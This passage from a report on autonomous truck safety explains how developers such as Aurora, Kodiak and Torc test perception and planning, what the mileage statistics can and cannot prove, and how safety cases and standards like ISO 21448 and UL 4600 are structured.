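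A related study, Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), covers 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in Sacramento County, California. In the videos of decision-making tests, other vehicles and pedestrians appear as plain boxes. For a wrong-way driver, Aurora used a separate tool that tests long-range perception. Aurora says it varied details from the police reports, so the tests recreate similar crashes rather than the exact ones. The study concludes only that Aurora's system would not have caused any of the 14.

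A test is easier to pass when the automated truck replaces the vehicle that started the crash. Waymo had earlier simulated its car in 72 crashes drawn from a census of fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona. The car avoided every collision when it replaced the vehicle that started the crash, and 82% when it had to respond to someone else's mistake.

The 29 crashes are also a sample of human failures. People crash because they are tired, distracted or driving too fast, and a computer should avoid most of those crashes. But like NHTSA's catalogue, the sample leaves out the hazards that people handle safely. Suppose human truck drivers on the same road steered round 10,000 pieces of debris in those five years. Automated trucks that failed to detect one piece in 200 would have hit 50 of them, and none of those collisions would appear among the 29.

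Twenty-nine successes are few, even for a test of human-style crashes. If the 29 were a random sample of such crashes, a system that failed in almost one out of ten would have about a 5% chance of passing every test. The study is reasonable evidence that Aurora's planner doesn't repeat common human errors, but only weak evidence about what its perception misses.

### People lying on a test track

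Aurora uses closed tracks to stage the pedestrian postures that its trucks have never encountered on public roads. Its posture categories range from standing to crouching to lying, and the staged scenes include people lying along the lane, across it or diagonally.

Aurora also runs this programme itself, but it doesn't have to assume anything about detection here because real sensors record the scene. The recordings are also used for training, so it's important to reserve some scenes for testing, with different clothing and preferably on a different track. Otherwise the network may learn to recognise the staged scenes instead of people lying in roads. Aurora hasn't published how often its system detects these pedestrians, or from how far away.

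A truck would have to detect a person in time in 299 track runs without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that it does so in at least 99% of cases. At ten minutes a run, testing with a person in one posture and one kind of light would take about 50 hours.

### How much has a developer covered?

Simulation is much faster than physical testing, but the number of possible scenes multiplies with each condition that varies. A debris test might vary eight things: the object's size, reflectivity and position, the light, the wetness and slope of the road, and the traffic beside and behind the truck. With ten values for each, there are 100 million combinations, and 50,000 tests would cover 0.05% of them.

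Scenario coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests include. Covering every combination is impractical, so engineers can aim to include every pair of values at least once. With eight features that each have ten possible values, this takes about 200 tests. Those tests would include a dark tyre on a wet road. But any three of the features have 1,000 possible combinations, and 200 tests can include at most a fifth of them. They could easily miss a failure that occurs only with a dark tyre, a wet road and a car in the next lane.

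A coverage figure also depends on which hazards the developer listed. A developer who never thought of mattresses can reach 100% without testing one. Coverage doesn't measure how often the truck will fail on the road, because it counts common and rare combinations equally.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Testing scenes in the proportions in which they occur on the road would give a failure rate, but nearly all the runs would be uneventful. Importance sampling deliberately tests dangerous scenes too often and then corrects for it. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes how this gives a less variable estimate than ordinary random sampling. The estimated probability of failure is

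p ≈ (1/N) · Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs and xᵢ is the scene in run i. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. f(xᵢ) is how likely the scene is on the road, and q(xᵢ) is how likely the tests are to pick it. Each collision is weighted by f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), so if the tests pick a scene 500 times as often as it occurs on the road, a collision in that scene counts as 1/500 of a collision.

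Suppose one debris encounter in 1,000 combines a dark tyre, a wet road and a blocked next lane. The truck hits the tyre in 20% of those encounters and avoids the debris in all others, so its true failure rate is 1 in 5,000 encounters. A test of 1,000 random encounters would have an 82% chance of producing no collisions.

Now the developer makes half of the 1,000 runs use the difficult combination. About 100 of them end in a collision, and each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which is the correct rate. The typical error is about 10%, and ordinary sampling would need around 500,000 runs to be as accurate.

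The estimated failure rate is proportional to f, the developer's figure for how often the difficult combination occurs. If the combination is really ten times as common, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. Every kind of scene in which the truck can fail must also have some chance of being tested, a condition that *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states formally.

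Suppose overturned trailers make up one obstacle in 1,000 and the truck also hits half of them, but the model doesn't include them. The true failure rate is then about 0.0007, while the estimate stays at 0.0002. Running more tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

### Finding collisions in a commercial truck planner

Warner, Eddy and colleagues tried related methods on a commercial truck planner (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The researchers work at Stanford and at Torc, which supported the project. In their simulation, a vehicle merges into the truck's lane while random errors distort the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. At 100 metres, the typical error along the road is 3 metres.

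The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary random runs, which took 26 hours. Warner and colleagues then used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program looks for the most likely errors that cause a crash. After training, the program caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly always with the same pattern of errors. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches of this kind usually cover only a limited part of the possible failures.

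A second method trained a generative model on the most dangerous error patterns. It found only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and came from much more likely errors. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. These figures aren't crash rates, because the methods deliberately search for collisions and Warner and colleagues didn't convert the results into a rate for the road.

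Warner and colleagues treat their error model as an upper limit on sensor error, so a truck with more accurate sensors should be at least as safe as the simulated one. That holds only if real errors behave like the simulated ones. The model draws a new random error at each moment, whereas a real system might misplace a vehicle by 3 metres in the same direction for several seconds. Warner and colleagues also do not examine how the simulation differs from reality.

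More importantly, the simulated truck always detects the other vehicle. The model can shift a detected object but can't make the truck miss one, so no amount of sampling would produce a crash with a tyre that the perception software never detected.

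## How safe is safe enough, and can miles driven show it?

A fleet of driverless trucks would have to drive about 200 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate is no higher than that of human truck drivers. By the end of June 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles, or about 0.2% of that distance. Matching human drivers is only one possible safety standard, and a fleet can meet it while failing others.

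### Safe compared with what?

Aurora aims for trucks that are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads", and judges this separately for each use and setting. American vehicle safety law and standards such as ISO 21448 similarly say there should be no unreasonable risk. Neither test sets a numerical limit, so someone has to judge what is acceptable or reasonable. A defect that rarely hurts anyone can still be an unreasonable risk if the developer knows about it and could easily fix it.

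Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, said in 2020 that the company would not deploy its system until it could "comprehensively demonstrate" that the system was safer than an average human truck driver, according to Baker's *Kodiak Robotics releases safety report on self-driving technology*.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than average human driving: vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The average includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at a phone. If they drive 10% of the miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else, the average crash rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 times the rate of attentive drivers. A truck 20% safer than that average would still crash about 50% more often than an attentive driver.

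The average also depends on the state of the industry. Fong describes many small American carriers as fly-by-night operations that regularly break basic rules, and argues that regulation and social investment make roads safe more than technology does. SambaSafety (2026), which sells driver-monitoring services, reports that the rate at which large trucks are involved in fatal crashes has risen 42% since 2009. By that measure, a driverless truck that only matched today's average would have been much worse than average in 2009.

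A fourth standard requires that risk not increase for any group of road users or in any kind of situation, even if total crashes fall. The invented figures below show how a fleet can be safer than the average driver and still fail this test.

| Fatal crashes per billion miles | Average truck drivers | Attentive truck drivers | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| With other vehicles | 12 | 6 | 6 |
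| With people on foot | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 11 |

The fleet has 27% fewer fatal crashes than average drivers, so it would satisfy Burnette. But it has more fatal crashes than attentive drivers, and it kills people on foot more often than average drivers do. If most of those people were roadworkers whom the software failed to recognise, a regulator could justifiably call that an unreasonable risk, whatever the total number of fatal crashes.

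In September 2023, Cruise reported that its robotaxis had had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. A month later, one of them dragged a pedestrian. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

### Koopman's case against averages

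Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon, has long argued that a good average safety record is not enough. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list exchange about how many test miles would be enough, he pointed other engineers to his talk *How Safe Is Safe Enough*. One objection is that total harm can fall while risk shifts, for example from people in cars to pedestrians who never agreed to take part. Another concerns negligence. A truck driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape blame by pointing to a million safe miles, and Koopman thinks a company shouldn't be able to either. He also objects that a promise to save lives is a forecast, because nobody knows the average when the trucks first go out.

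Developers commonly reply that delay also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the research institute RAND, estimated that releasing automated cars when they are slightly safer than people would save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Aurora expected seven new routes for its trucks to raise its addressable market to more than 3.6 billion vehicle miles. If that is an annual figure, human drivers would have about 54 fatal crashes over those miles each year, and trucks that were 10% safer would prevent about five.

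That reply works only if the trucks really are 10% safer. Kodiak, announcing its work with the carrier Roehl, cites federal statistics that attribute more than 85% of truck crashes to human error. Automation would not necessarily prevent all of those crashes, because software makes its own errors. A 2020 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Baker also mentions, found that self-driving vehicles might prevent only about a third of all crashes.

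The fourth standard also has a statistical problem. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers in 20 different situations, and an analyst tests each one at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that the fleet will look significantly worse in at least one of them. A regulator therefore can't treat every such result as proof of a defect. But Koopman is right that a good overall safety record doesn't excuse a known defect. Developers can look for a physical cause, such as reflective clothing that interferes with detection, instead of waiting for enough deaths to reach a statistical conclusion.

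### What can a clean record prove?

In 2023, 5,472 people died in US crashes involving large trucks, according to a Department of Transportation estimate cited by Kodiak. Large trucks drive about 330 billion miles a year, which works out to about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The rate of fatal crashes is lower, about 1.5 per 100 million miles, because some crashes kill more than one person. These figures cover delivery and dump trucks as well as the Class 8 tractors that developers are automating.

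If fatal crashes occur independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of having none in N miles is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

For the upper bound to be no higher than 1.5 per 100 million miles, N must be at least 200 million.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, another RAND report, made this argument well known in 2016. It used the death rate for all American traffic, 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that, to show they are at least as safe, self-driving vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't show reliability by test driving alone before selling the vehicles.

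Even a good truck would probably fail the zero-crash test. If its true rate were half the human one, it would still average 1.5 fatal crashes in 200 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of having none. It could still show parity after a crash, but it would need more miles:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show parity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 200 million |
| 1 | 316 million |
| 2 | 420 million |
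| 3 | 517 million |

Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. A fleet that was 20% safer than human truck drivers would have to drive nearly 10 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer at all. A thousand trucks, each driving 200,000 miles a year, would take 48 years to cover that distance.

Mileage is more useful for detecting a truck that is much more dangerous than a human driver. A fleet needs to drive 40 million miles without a fatal crash to rule out a fatal-crash rate five times the human rate, and a thousand trucks would cover that distance in less than 11 weeks. However, the public would be sharing the road with the trucks before the developer knew whether their rate was that high.

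Aurora's 440,000 miles without a fatal crash put the upper bound on its fatal crash rate at about 680 per 100 million miles, more than 450 times the human rate. Nobody thinks its trucks are anywhere near that dangerous. But average human drivers would also have a 99.3% chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash, so Aurora's record is almost no evidence of whether its trucks are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

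The comparison also has to cover similar roads and weather. Aurora's miles lean towards fair weather, because bad weather so often constrained its driverless operations in 2025. They are also mostly highway miles, and American interstates have fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads. The national truck figure includes driving on icy bridges and country roads. If human truck drivers have half the average rate on the roads and in the weather where Aurora operates, showing parity with them takes 400 million miles.

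### The record so far

Companies reported only 37 crashes involving automated heavy vehicles to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. Aurora's driverless highway service was only two months old when that period ended, so almost all of the 37 must have involved vehicles with somebody on board. NHTSA's breakdown doesn't give the causes, so it's impossible to say how many were the automated vehicle's fault. In the three truck crashes described earlier, the only reported injury was to a safety driver whose truck another driver had forced off the road.

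Calculating a rate from the thirty-seven crashes requires the total miles driven, which developers publish only in part. Even with the miles, a comparison with human drivers would be difficult. The reports make automated trucks look worse by including minor scrapes that a human driver might never mention to the police, but a safety driver prevents some crashes by taking over, so the trucks also look safer than they would without one.

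The main public record on driverless trucks is Aurora's own reporting. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Aurora still reported no collisions attributed to its system. That count excludes any collision Aurora blames on someone else. An observer was in the cab for most of the miles.

A fair comparison would count only the crashes that human truck drivers caused. Police record roughly 500,000 large-truck crashes a year, or about 1.5 per million miles. If truck drivers cause half of them, an average driver would have a 72% chance of covering 440,000 miles without causing one. Aurora's record is consistent with a good system, but an ordinary truck driver would probably have matched it.

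Kodiak has more driverless hours than Aurora, but in easier conditions. By the end of September 2026, 37 customer trucks had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). That is roughly eight times the 7,300 hours Aurora's 440,000 miles would take at 60 mph. But CFi.CN describes Kodiak's Permian Basin trucks as a low-speed fleet. Under the assumptions used earlier, a truck doing 20 mph on a dry road can stop within about 23 metres, so those hours provide little evidence that the trucks can detect a stopped car from 150 metres or more.

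### Can smaller crashes and near misses fill the gap?

Less severe crashes are much more common, so a fleet can collect useful data on them sooner. The rates here are rounded national figures for large trucks and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to show parity |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.5 | 200 million |
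| Causing injury | about 35 | about 9 million |
| Recorded by police | about 150 | about 2 million |

A fleet of 200 trucks, the size Aurora expected to reach by the end of 2026, could drive 2 million miles in less than three weeks. It would probably have one or two crashes in that time, since other drivers run into trucks, but it would soon drive enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

It is difficult to infer how often a truck will have fatal crashes from how often it has minor ones. Among human truck drivers, roughly one police-recorded crash in 100 is fatal. Suppose a driverless truck has half as many crashes, but its typical mistake is to miss an obstacle and hit it without braking, so that three in 100 are fatal. It would then have 2.25 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 50% more than human drivers.

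Near misses are more common than collisions, so an analyst can use them to estimate the collision rate. The analyst records how many seconds the truck was from each collision and extends the trend to zero seconds. For example, a fleet might come within three seconds of a collision 1,000 times per million miles, within two seconds 100 times and within one second 10 times. If the trend continues, it will have one collision per million miles. This can work well for cars that cut in or brake suddenly, but not for a tyre on the road that the software never detects, because the truck's log has no object to measure the distance to.

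Ordinary objects beside the road can provide some of the missing evidence. Each disabled vehicle a truck passes on the shoulder tests whether the system detects stationary vehicles from far enough away, and engineers can measure the detection distance by replaying the recording. If the system detects 3,000 such vehicles in a row from more than 149 metres, its miss rate for similar vehicles is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the 3/N rule. A developer could publish that figure now, though it wouldn't apply to overturned trailers or people lying in the road.

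Kodiak has instead publicised a score for driving behaviour. The Trucker reported that Nauto, a maker of fleet safety technology, gave Kodiak's system 98 out of 100. Fleets that use Nauto's technology average 78, and fleets without it average 63. Nauto found that each ten extra points cut collision risk by about 21%. At that rate, Kodiak's system would have about 38% fewer collisions than fleets with Nauto's technology and 56% fewer than fleets without it.

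Those percentages are hard to trust for a driverless truck. Kodiak scored 100 for inattentive driving, but a computer doesn't text or fall asleep, so it would get that score even if it missed every piece of debris on the road. The link between scores and collisions presumably comes from human drivers, whose phone use and tailgating are signs of wider carelessness. Software can keep a safe following distance and still fail to recognise an overturned trailer.

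### Why robotaxi results don't settle it

Waymo's robotaxis have the strongest public record of any driverless vehicles. In 2025 Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to that January, with human driving on similar streets. They found that the robotaxis had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections than human drivers would have had. This answers one of Koopman's objections for those cars, because the lower crash total did not come at the expense of pedestrians.

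The researchers worked for Waymo, but an earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re had similar results. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Liability claims are a useful check because the company doesn't decide on its own who was at fault. Truck developers could publish the same kind of figure. Neither study could show much about deaths, because average American drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash even in 56.7 million miles.

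These results are good evidence that automated driving can be safer than human driving, at least in cities. But a large part of the benefit came at intersections, which an interstate doesn't have. A truck on a highway also needs to see much farther ahead than a car at city speed. A loaded truck at 65 mph carries about 85 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 30 mph, so the same mistake is more likely to kill someone. Aurora also uses different perception software from Waymo, so the good record of Waymo's cars doesn't show how far away Aurora's trucks can detect a tyre.

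### Each release partly resets the count

The 3/N rule assumes the truck stays the same for all N miles. About 250,000 of Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles came before the January 2026 software release that added driving in rain and heavy wind. Nearly all of the 440,000 were driven with older sensors and computers than those on the trucks Aurora introduced in July.

A new release is usually an improvement, but retraining a neural network changes how it responds to everything, including hazards it used to handle well. A release that detects more debris might detect fewer crouching people. If Aurora counted each mile before January as half a mile, it would have 315,000 miles of evidence instead of 440,000. If it counted only miles on the new hardware, it would have started again almost from zero in July.

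A larger fleet gathers evidence faster, but frequent releases limit the miles driven on each one. If a new release came out every three months, 1,000 trucks would drive about 50 million miles on it. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper bound on that release's fatal crash rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, four times the human rate. To show parity with human drivers before the next release, a developer would need 4,000 trucks and no fatal crashes.

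To count miles driven on older software as evidence for a new release, a developer has to show that the new release is at least as safe as the one before. For recorded hazards, engineers can replay the recordings and check that the new software detects each hazard at least as early as the old software did. For hazards that haven't been recorded, the developer needs evidence other than miles driven.

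## How is a safety case built?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer starts with one broad claim about the truck and splits it into narrower ones until a test, an analysis or a record can support each one. Aurora's case for trucks with nobody in the cab has almost 500 claims. No fleet has driven far enough to prove its safety by mileage, so the decision to remove the driver depends mostly on this argument.

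### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "a loaded truck can stop from 65 mph within 149 metres on a dry road". The evidence for it might be brake tests. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument might be that the test truck had a full load and brakes worn to the fleet's limit, so other trucks in the fleet should stop at least as quickly.

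The context states what the claim applies to, including the truck model and the ODD. An assumption is something the developer relies on but doesn't prove, for example that mechanics always replace brakes at the wear limit. If they don't, the brake tests are still accurate but no longer support the claim.

A safety case needs claims, evidence to support them, and an argument that connects the two. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) calls evidence without a claim "simply trivia". The argument is the easiest part to leave out. A folder with a thousand passed tests contains plenty of evidence, but without an argument nobody can tell which danger each test addresses, or which dangers have no test.

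Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, in one of two notations. Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. It shows a claim as a "goal" in a rectangle, the reasoning for splitting it as a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and evidence as a "solution" in a circle. Context and assumptions have their own symbols, and a small diamond marks a goal that still needs work. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, from the London consultancy Adelard, has three main symbols, one for each word in its name. GSN makes assumptions easier to spot, but a developer can express the same case in either notation.

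Safety cases come from industries where accidents are rare and very destructive. In 1988, explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this law in 1992. Aurora says it adapted its approach from the nuclear, aviation, rail and medical device industries.

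Traditionally, engineers designed and tested a system first and wrote the safety case at the end. Tim Kelly, who developed much of GSN at York, proposed writing it in three stages instead: a preliminary version once the requirements are settled, an interim one after the first design and tests, and an operational one before the system enters service. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* and find that the car industry still often leaves the safety argument until last. One of them works for a subsidiary of TRATON, which also owns the maker of Aurora's International trucks.

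Engineers who collect evidence before writing their claims tend to build the argument around whatever they already have. For example, a truck developer with 10,000 recordings of cars on the shoulder and five of tyres in the lane will find it much easier to write a claim about stopped cars than one about tyres. If the developer writes the claim about tyres first, the shortage of recordings is obvious while there is still time to make more.

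### Aurora's framework

Aurora's top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Its framework divides this among five principles:

- **Proficient:** the truck drives well when all its parts work, in rare situations as well as ordinary ones. Claims about detecting hazards belong here.
- **Fail-safe:** the truck detects its own faults and limits their effects.
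- **Continuously improving:** Aurora uses data from the fleet to find problems and correct them.
- **Resilient:** the truck can withstand misuse, attacks and events it can't avoid.
- **Trustworthy:** the company has a sound safety culture, is open about its work and accepts outside review.

Trust belongs in a safety case because the company's own staff produce nearly all the evidence. The case therefore depends on whether they feel free to report a bad result.

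The framework is a template from which Aurora selects the claims that apply to each kind of operation, a step it calls tailoring. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving on public roads with a person behind the wheel, almost 500 without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. Some claims no longer apply when the cab is empty, such as one that only qualified operators can get the keys, but many more are added. A case also applies only to a particular vehicle and ODD, so evidence from the Dallas–Houston route doesn't automatically apply to a different truck or to mountain roads.

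Aurora assigns each claim in the safety case to a team, which has to produce product evidence and process evidence. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence shows that the team obtained those results systematically and that other people checked the work enough. Assessors then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. If a requirement passes its tests, Aurora adds the results to the safety case and closes the claim.

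If a requirement fails, the matter can go to the Safety Review Board, a group of Aurora's senior leaders. The board can have the problem resolved or mitigated, or it can accept the risk. It reviews the state of the safety cases every quarter and can approve, restrict or postpone an operation. Aurora also weighs business and legal risks in its release process, but it requires a completed safety case for driverless operation on public roads.

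Beuse (2025) writes in *Guiding the Industry* that Aurora has closed safety cases for several releases and is the only company to have published its own framework. Aurora has published its claims but not the evidence behind them. An outsider can therefore check whether Aurora left out a topic, but not how well its trucks did in the tests or which risks the board accepted.

### Kodiak's percentages and probabilities

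Kodiak defines a safety case in much the same way and writes a separate one for each operating environment. Its highway case builds on the one it completed for its driverless trucks in the Permian Basin.

Kodiak publishes the share of claims and evidence in its highway safety case that are "materially complete". Kodiak (2026) reported that this share rose from 84% in February to 93% at the end of August, and CFi.CN gives 99% for the end of October. Kodiak won't begin driverless highway service until the case is complete.

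This percentage measures how much of the paperwork and testing is finished, so it isn't a safety score. If Kodiak's case had 500 claims of equal weight, five would still be open at 99%, and one of those could be about debris. Kodiak doesn't explain how it weights the claims. In September it said the remaining work was mostly final verification and validation, which test whether the truck works as intended.

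On 1 December 2026, Kodiak published a voluntary safety self-assessment, a report that NHTSA encourages developers to produce. It was Kodiak's first since 2020, when the company had ten trucks, each with a safety driver. *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks* (Guthrie, 2026) presents the new report as preparation for unsupervised highway service. In the 2020 report, Kodiak's founders promised to prove the safety of their driverless trucks "mathematically and in plain English", according to FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics details safety profile of self-driving technology*.

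The mathematical part is a method from the nuclear and aerospace industries, probabilistic risk assessment, which Kodiak's self-assessment also covers. Smith, in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, describes how Kodiak divides driving into scenarios and estimates three things for each. In its simplest form, the rate of severe collisions per mile is

r = Σ Eᵢ·Lᵢ·Sᵢ

Eᵢ is how many times per mile the truck meets scenario i, Lᵢ is the chance that a collision follows, and Sᵢ is the chance that the collision is severe. Kodiak compares the results with collision rates for human drivers in similar conditions.

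Kodiak uses Bayesian statistics, which start from an initial estimate and adjust it as data comes in. Smith says that missing evidence therefore counts against the truck. For example, if an analyst starts by treating every collision probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the estimate after n tests without a collision is 1/(n + 2). That is 1 in 12 after ten tests and about 1 in 1,000 after a thousand. A scenario with few tests keeps a high estimated risk until it has more.

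This is an advantage over a list of passed tests, but it has two limits. With little data, the result depends heavily on the starting estimate, and Smith doesn't give Kodiak's. The sum also includes only scenarios that somebody listed, so missing evidence about any other scenario doesn't count against the truck.

Kodiak tries to find the missing scenarios with BreakPoint, a simulation tool that adds realistic errors to the signals inside the driving system and searches for combinations that lead to a collision. In one case, the tool showed that Kodiak's perception software could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles on the industrial routes. Smith estimates that trucks would have had to drive tens of thousands of miles on the road for this to happen once.

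That is a useful discovery, but the problem wasn't very rare. If Kodiak's customer trucks averaged 20 mph over their roughly 58,000 driverless hours, an error that occurred once in 50,000 miles would have come up about 23 times. Smith also doesn't say whether BreakPoint's errors include the perception software failing to report an object at all, the error that matters most for debris.

Torc appears to have published more about its research than about its safety case. Its long-range detection tests with Princeton and its search with Stanford for failures in a truck planner could both serve as evidence in a safety case. But the papers don't state which claims the results would support, or what performance Torc requires before it removes the driver. Of the three developers, Aurora has published the most of its safety argument, and Kodiak has published the most about how it calculates risk. None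 of them has published enough evidence for an outsider to repeat its safety assessment.

### A worked branch: debris in the lane

One example is the claim that the truck detects debris that could cause harm in time to avoid it. The claim covers a loaded truck driving at up to 65 mph between Dallas and Houston, by day and night, in rain, fog and dust but not on ice. No developer appears to have published a branch of a safety case like this with its numbers, so the requirements below are invented, except for the stopping distances calculated earlier.

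The developer first has to decide how often the truck may fail. Suppose it will accept one serious collision with debris per 100 million miles, and a truck meets harmful debris in its lane once every 5,000 miles. The truck would then have 20,000 encounters in 100 million miles. If one late detection in 20 leads to a serious collision, it can have at most 20 late detections, or 0.1% of encounters. This calculation reverses Kodiak's formula by starting from an acceptable collision rate and working out how well perception must perform.

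The claim then splits into four parts.

| Part | What the developer must show | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The test objects represent everything that could cause harm | Road crews' records, crash reports, tests of driving over objects | Anything under 10 cm high is safe to drive over |
| Distance | The truck can stop if it detects the object from 149 m on a dry road or 212 m on a wet one | Brake tests on worn trucks, logs of reaction times | A 1.5-second delay, then 4 m/s² (dry) or 2.5 m/s² (wet) |
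| Light | It detects each size of object from that distance by day, at night and facing a low sun | Replayed recordings, track tests with unlit objects | The test objects are as dark as real debris |
| Weather | In rain, fog and dust, it drives slowly enough to stop within its detection distance | Tests with dark objects in real rain, fog and dust | The truck estimates its own range correctly |

**Size.** The developer might sort objects into those of 10 to 30 cm, those of 30 cm to a metre, and anything larger. But a chain or cargo strap can be several metres long and only 2 cm thick, so it needs its own class. The wheel-well fire described earlier also casts doubt on the 10 cm limit. Engineers could test which planks, plates and straps a truck can safely drive over, and lower the limit if necessary. They would still need a separate argument that no harmful kind of object is missing from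 the list, and this argument is the weakest part of the branch.

The **distance** part of the safety case sets the target for every part below it, though it involves no perception itself. If the fleet's brakes turn out to deliver less than 4 m/s² of deceleration, 149 metres is too short and every detection test that used it is too easy.

Replayed recordings leave out debris that nobody noticed, so the developer also needs track tests. Four classes of object, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather (dry, rain, and fog or dust) make 36 combinations to test. For each one, showing with 95% confidence that the late-detection rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a late detection. Testing all 36 would take about 108,000 runs, or about two years of continuous testing at ten minutes per run.

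So the developer has to pool the results and assume that the mix of tests matches the mix on the road. A bad result in one combination can easily go unnoticed in the total. If small, dark objects on a wet road at night make up 5% of encounters and the truck detects 2% of them too late, that combination alone uses up the 0.1% allowance. The developer should test that combination far more often than easy ones, such as a mattress on a sunny day.

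By the rough estimate made earlier from Aurora's marketing figures, its lidar can detect a tyre about 210 metres away in clear air. Heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour would cut that to about 150 metres. The truck needs 212 metres to stop from 65 mph on a wet road, so with this lidar it would fail the requirement unless its other sensors detected the tyre from far enough away.

A review board like Aurora's would then have three options. It could resolve the problem by waiting for a better sensor or better software and repeating the tests. It could mitigate it by limiting the truck to 53 mph in heavy rain, so that it can stop within 150 metres. Or it could accept the risk, on the grounds that the 2.5 m/s² figure is very cautious and that a truck in good condition needs only about 133 metres to stop.

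Accepting the risk might be right for most trucks on most days. But a truck with worn tyres on polished asphalt that slowed at only 2.5 m/s² would hit the object at about 40 mph. Whether the perception test is enough to support the claim therefore depends on an assumption about tyres and brakes.

All four parts also need process evidence. The developer should have records showing that engineers kept the test objects out of the training data, that a second person checked the labels, and that the trucks run the same software that was tested. Aurora tracks versions of its own software, its driving logs and the software inside sensors it buys from suppliers, which makes the last point possible to check.

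The truck must also avoid the debris after detecting it, so separate branches of the safety case have to show that the planner chooses a safe response and that the steering and brakes carry it out.

### How the standards fit together

Each of the main standards covers a different part of the problem, and most of them overlap.

| Document | Subject | Use in the debris branch |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Showing that the truck notices a failed lidar and responds safely |
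| ISO 21448 | Performance limits of a system with no fault | Finding triggering conditions, such as dark rubber on a wet road |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning and other AI in vehicles | Showing that the training and test data include enough debris |
| ISO/TS 5083 | The whole ADS, from design to validation | Connecting the requirements to the ODD and the acceptable risk |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | Checking that the argument covers every relevant topic |
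| Industry guidance, October 2025 | The lowest-level claims | Turning "detects debris" into statements that a test can support |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could control it. Together, these ratings determine a level from A to D. At level D, the strictest, a common target is fewer than ten dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours. An alert driver can often correct a fault, which lowers the rating, but the developer can't count on that when the cab is empty.

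ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a working lidar missing a tyre on the road. It sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known or unknown and safe or unsafe, and developers use these areas to decide what to look for. Most of the light and weather tests in the debris branch of the safety case come from this standard.

UL 4600, published in 2020, was written principally by Koopman, the critic of average safety records. The standard lists the topics that a safety case has to address, and a developer who leaves one out has to justify the omission. This list makes the standard a good check on the part of the safety case where the main danger is something nobody thought of. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe a design.

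ISO/TS 5083, a newer technical specification, covers similar topics to UL 4600 from an engineering perspective. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL4600 & ISO5083* (2026) describes how both can contribute to a safety case at each stage, from defining the automated feature to setting the acceptable risk and validating the result.

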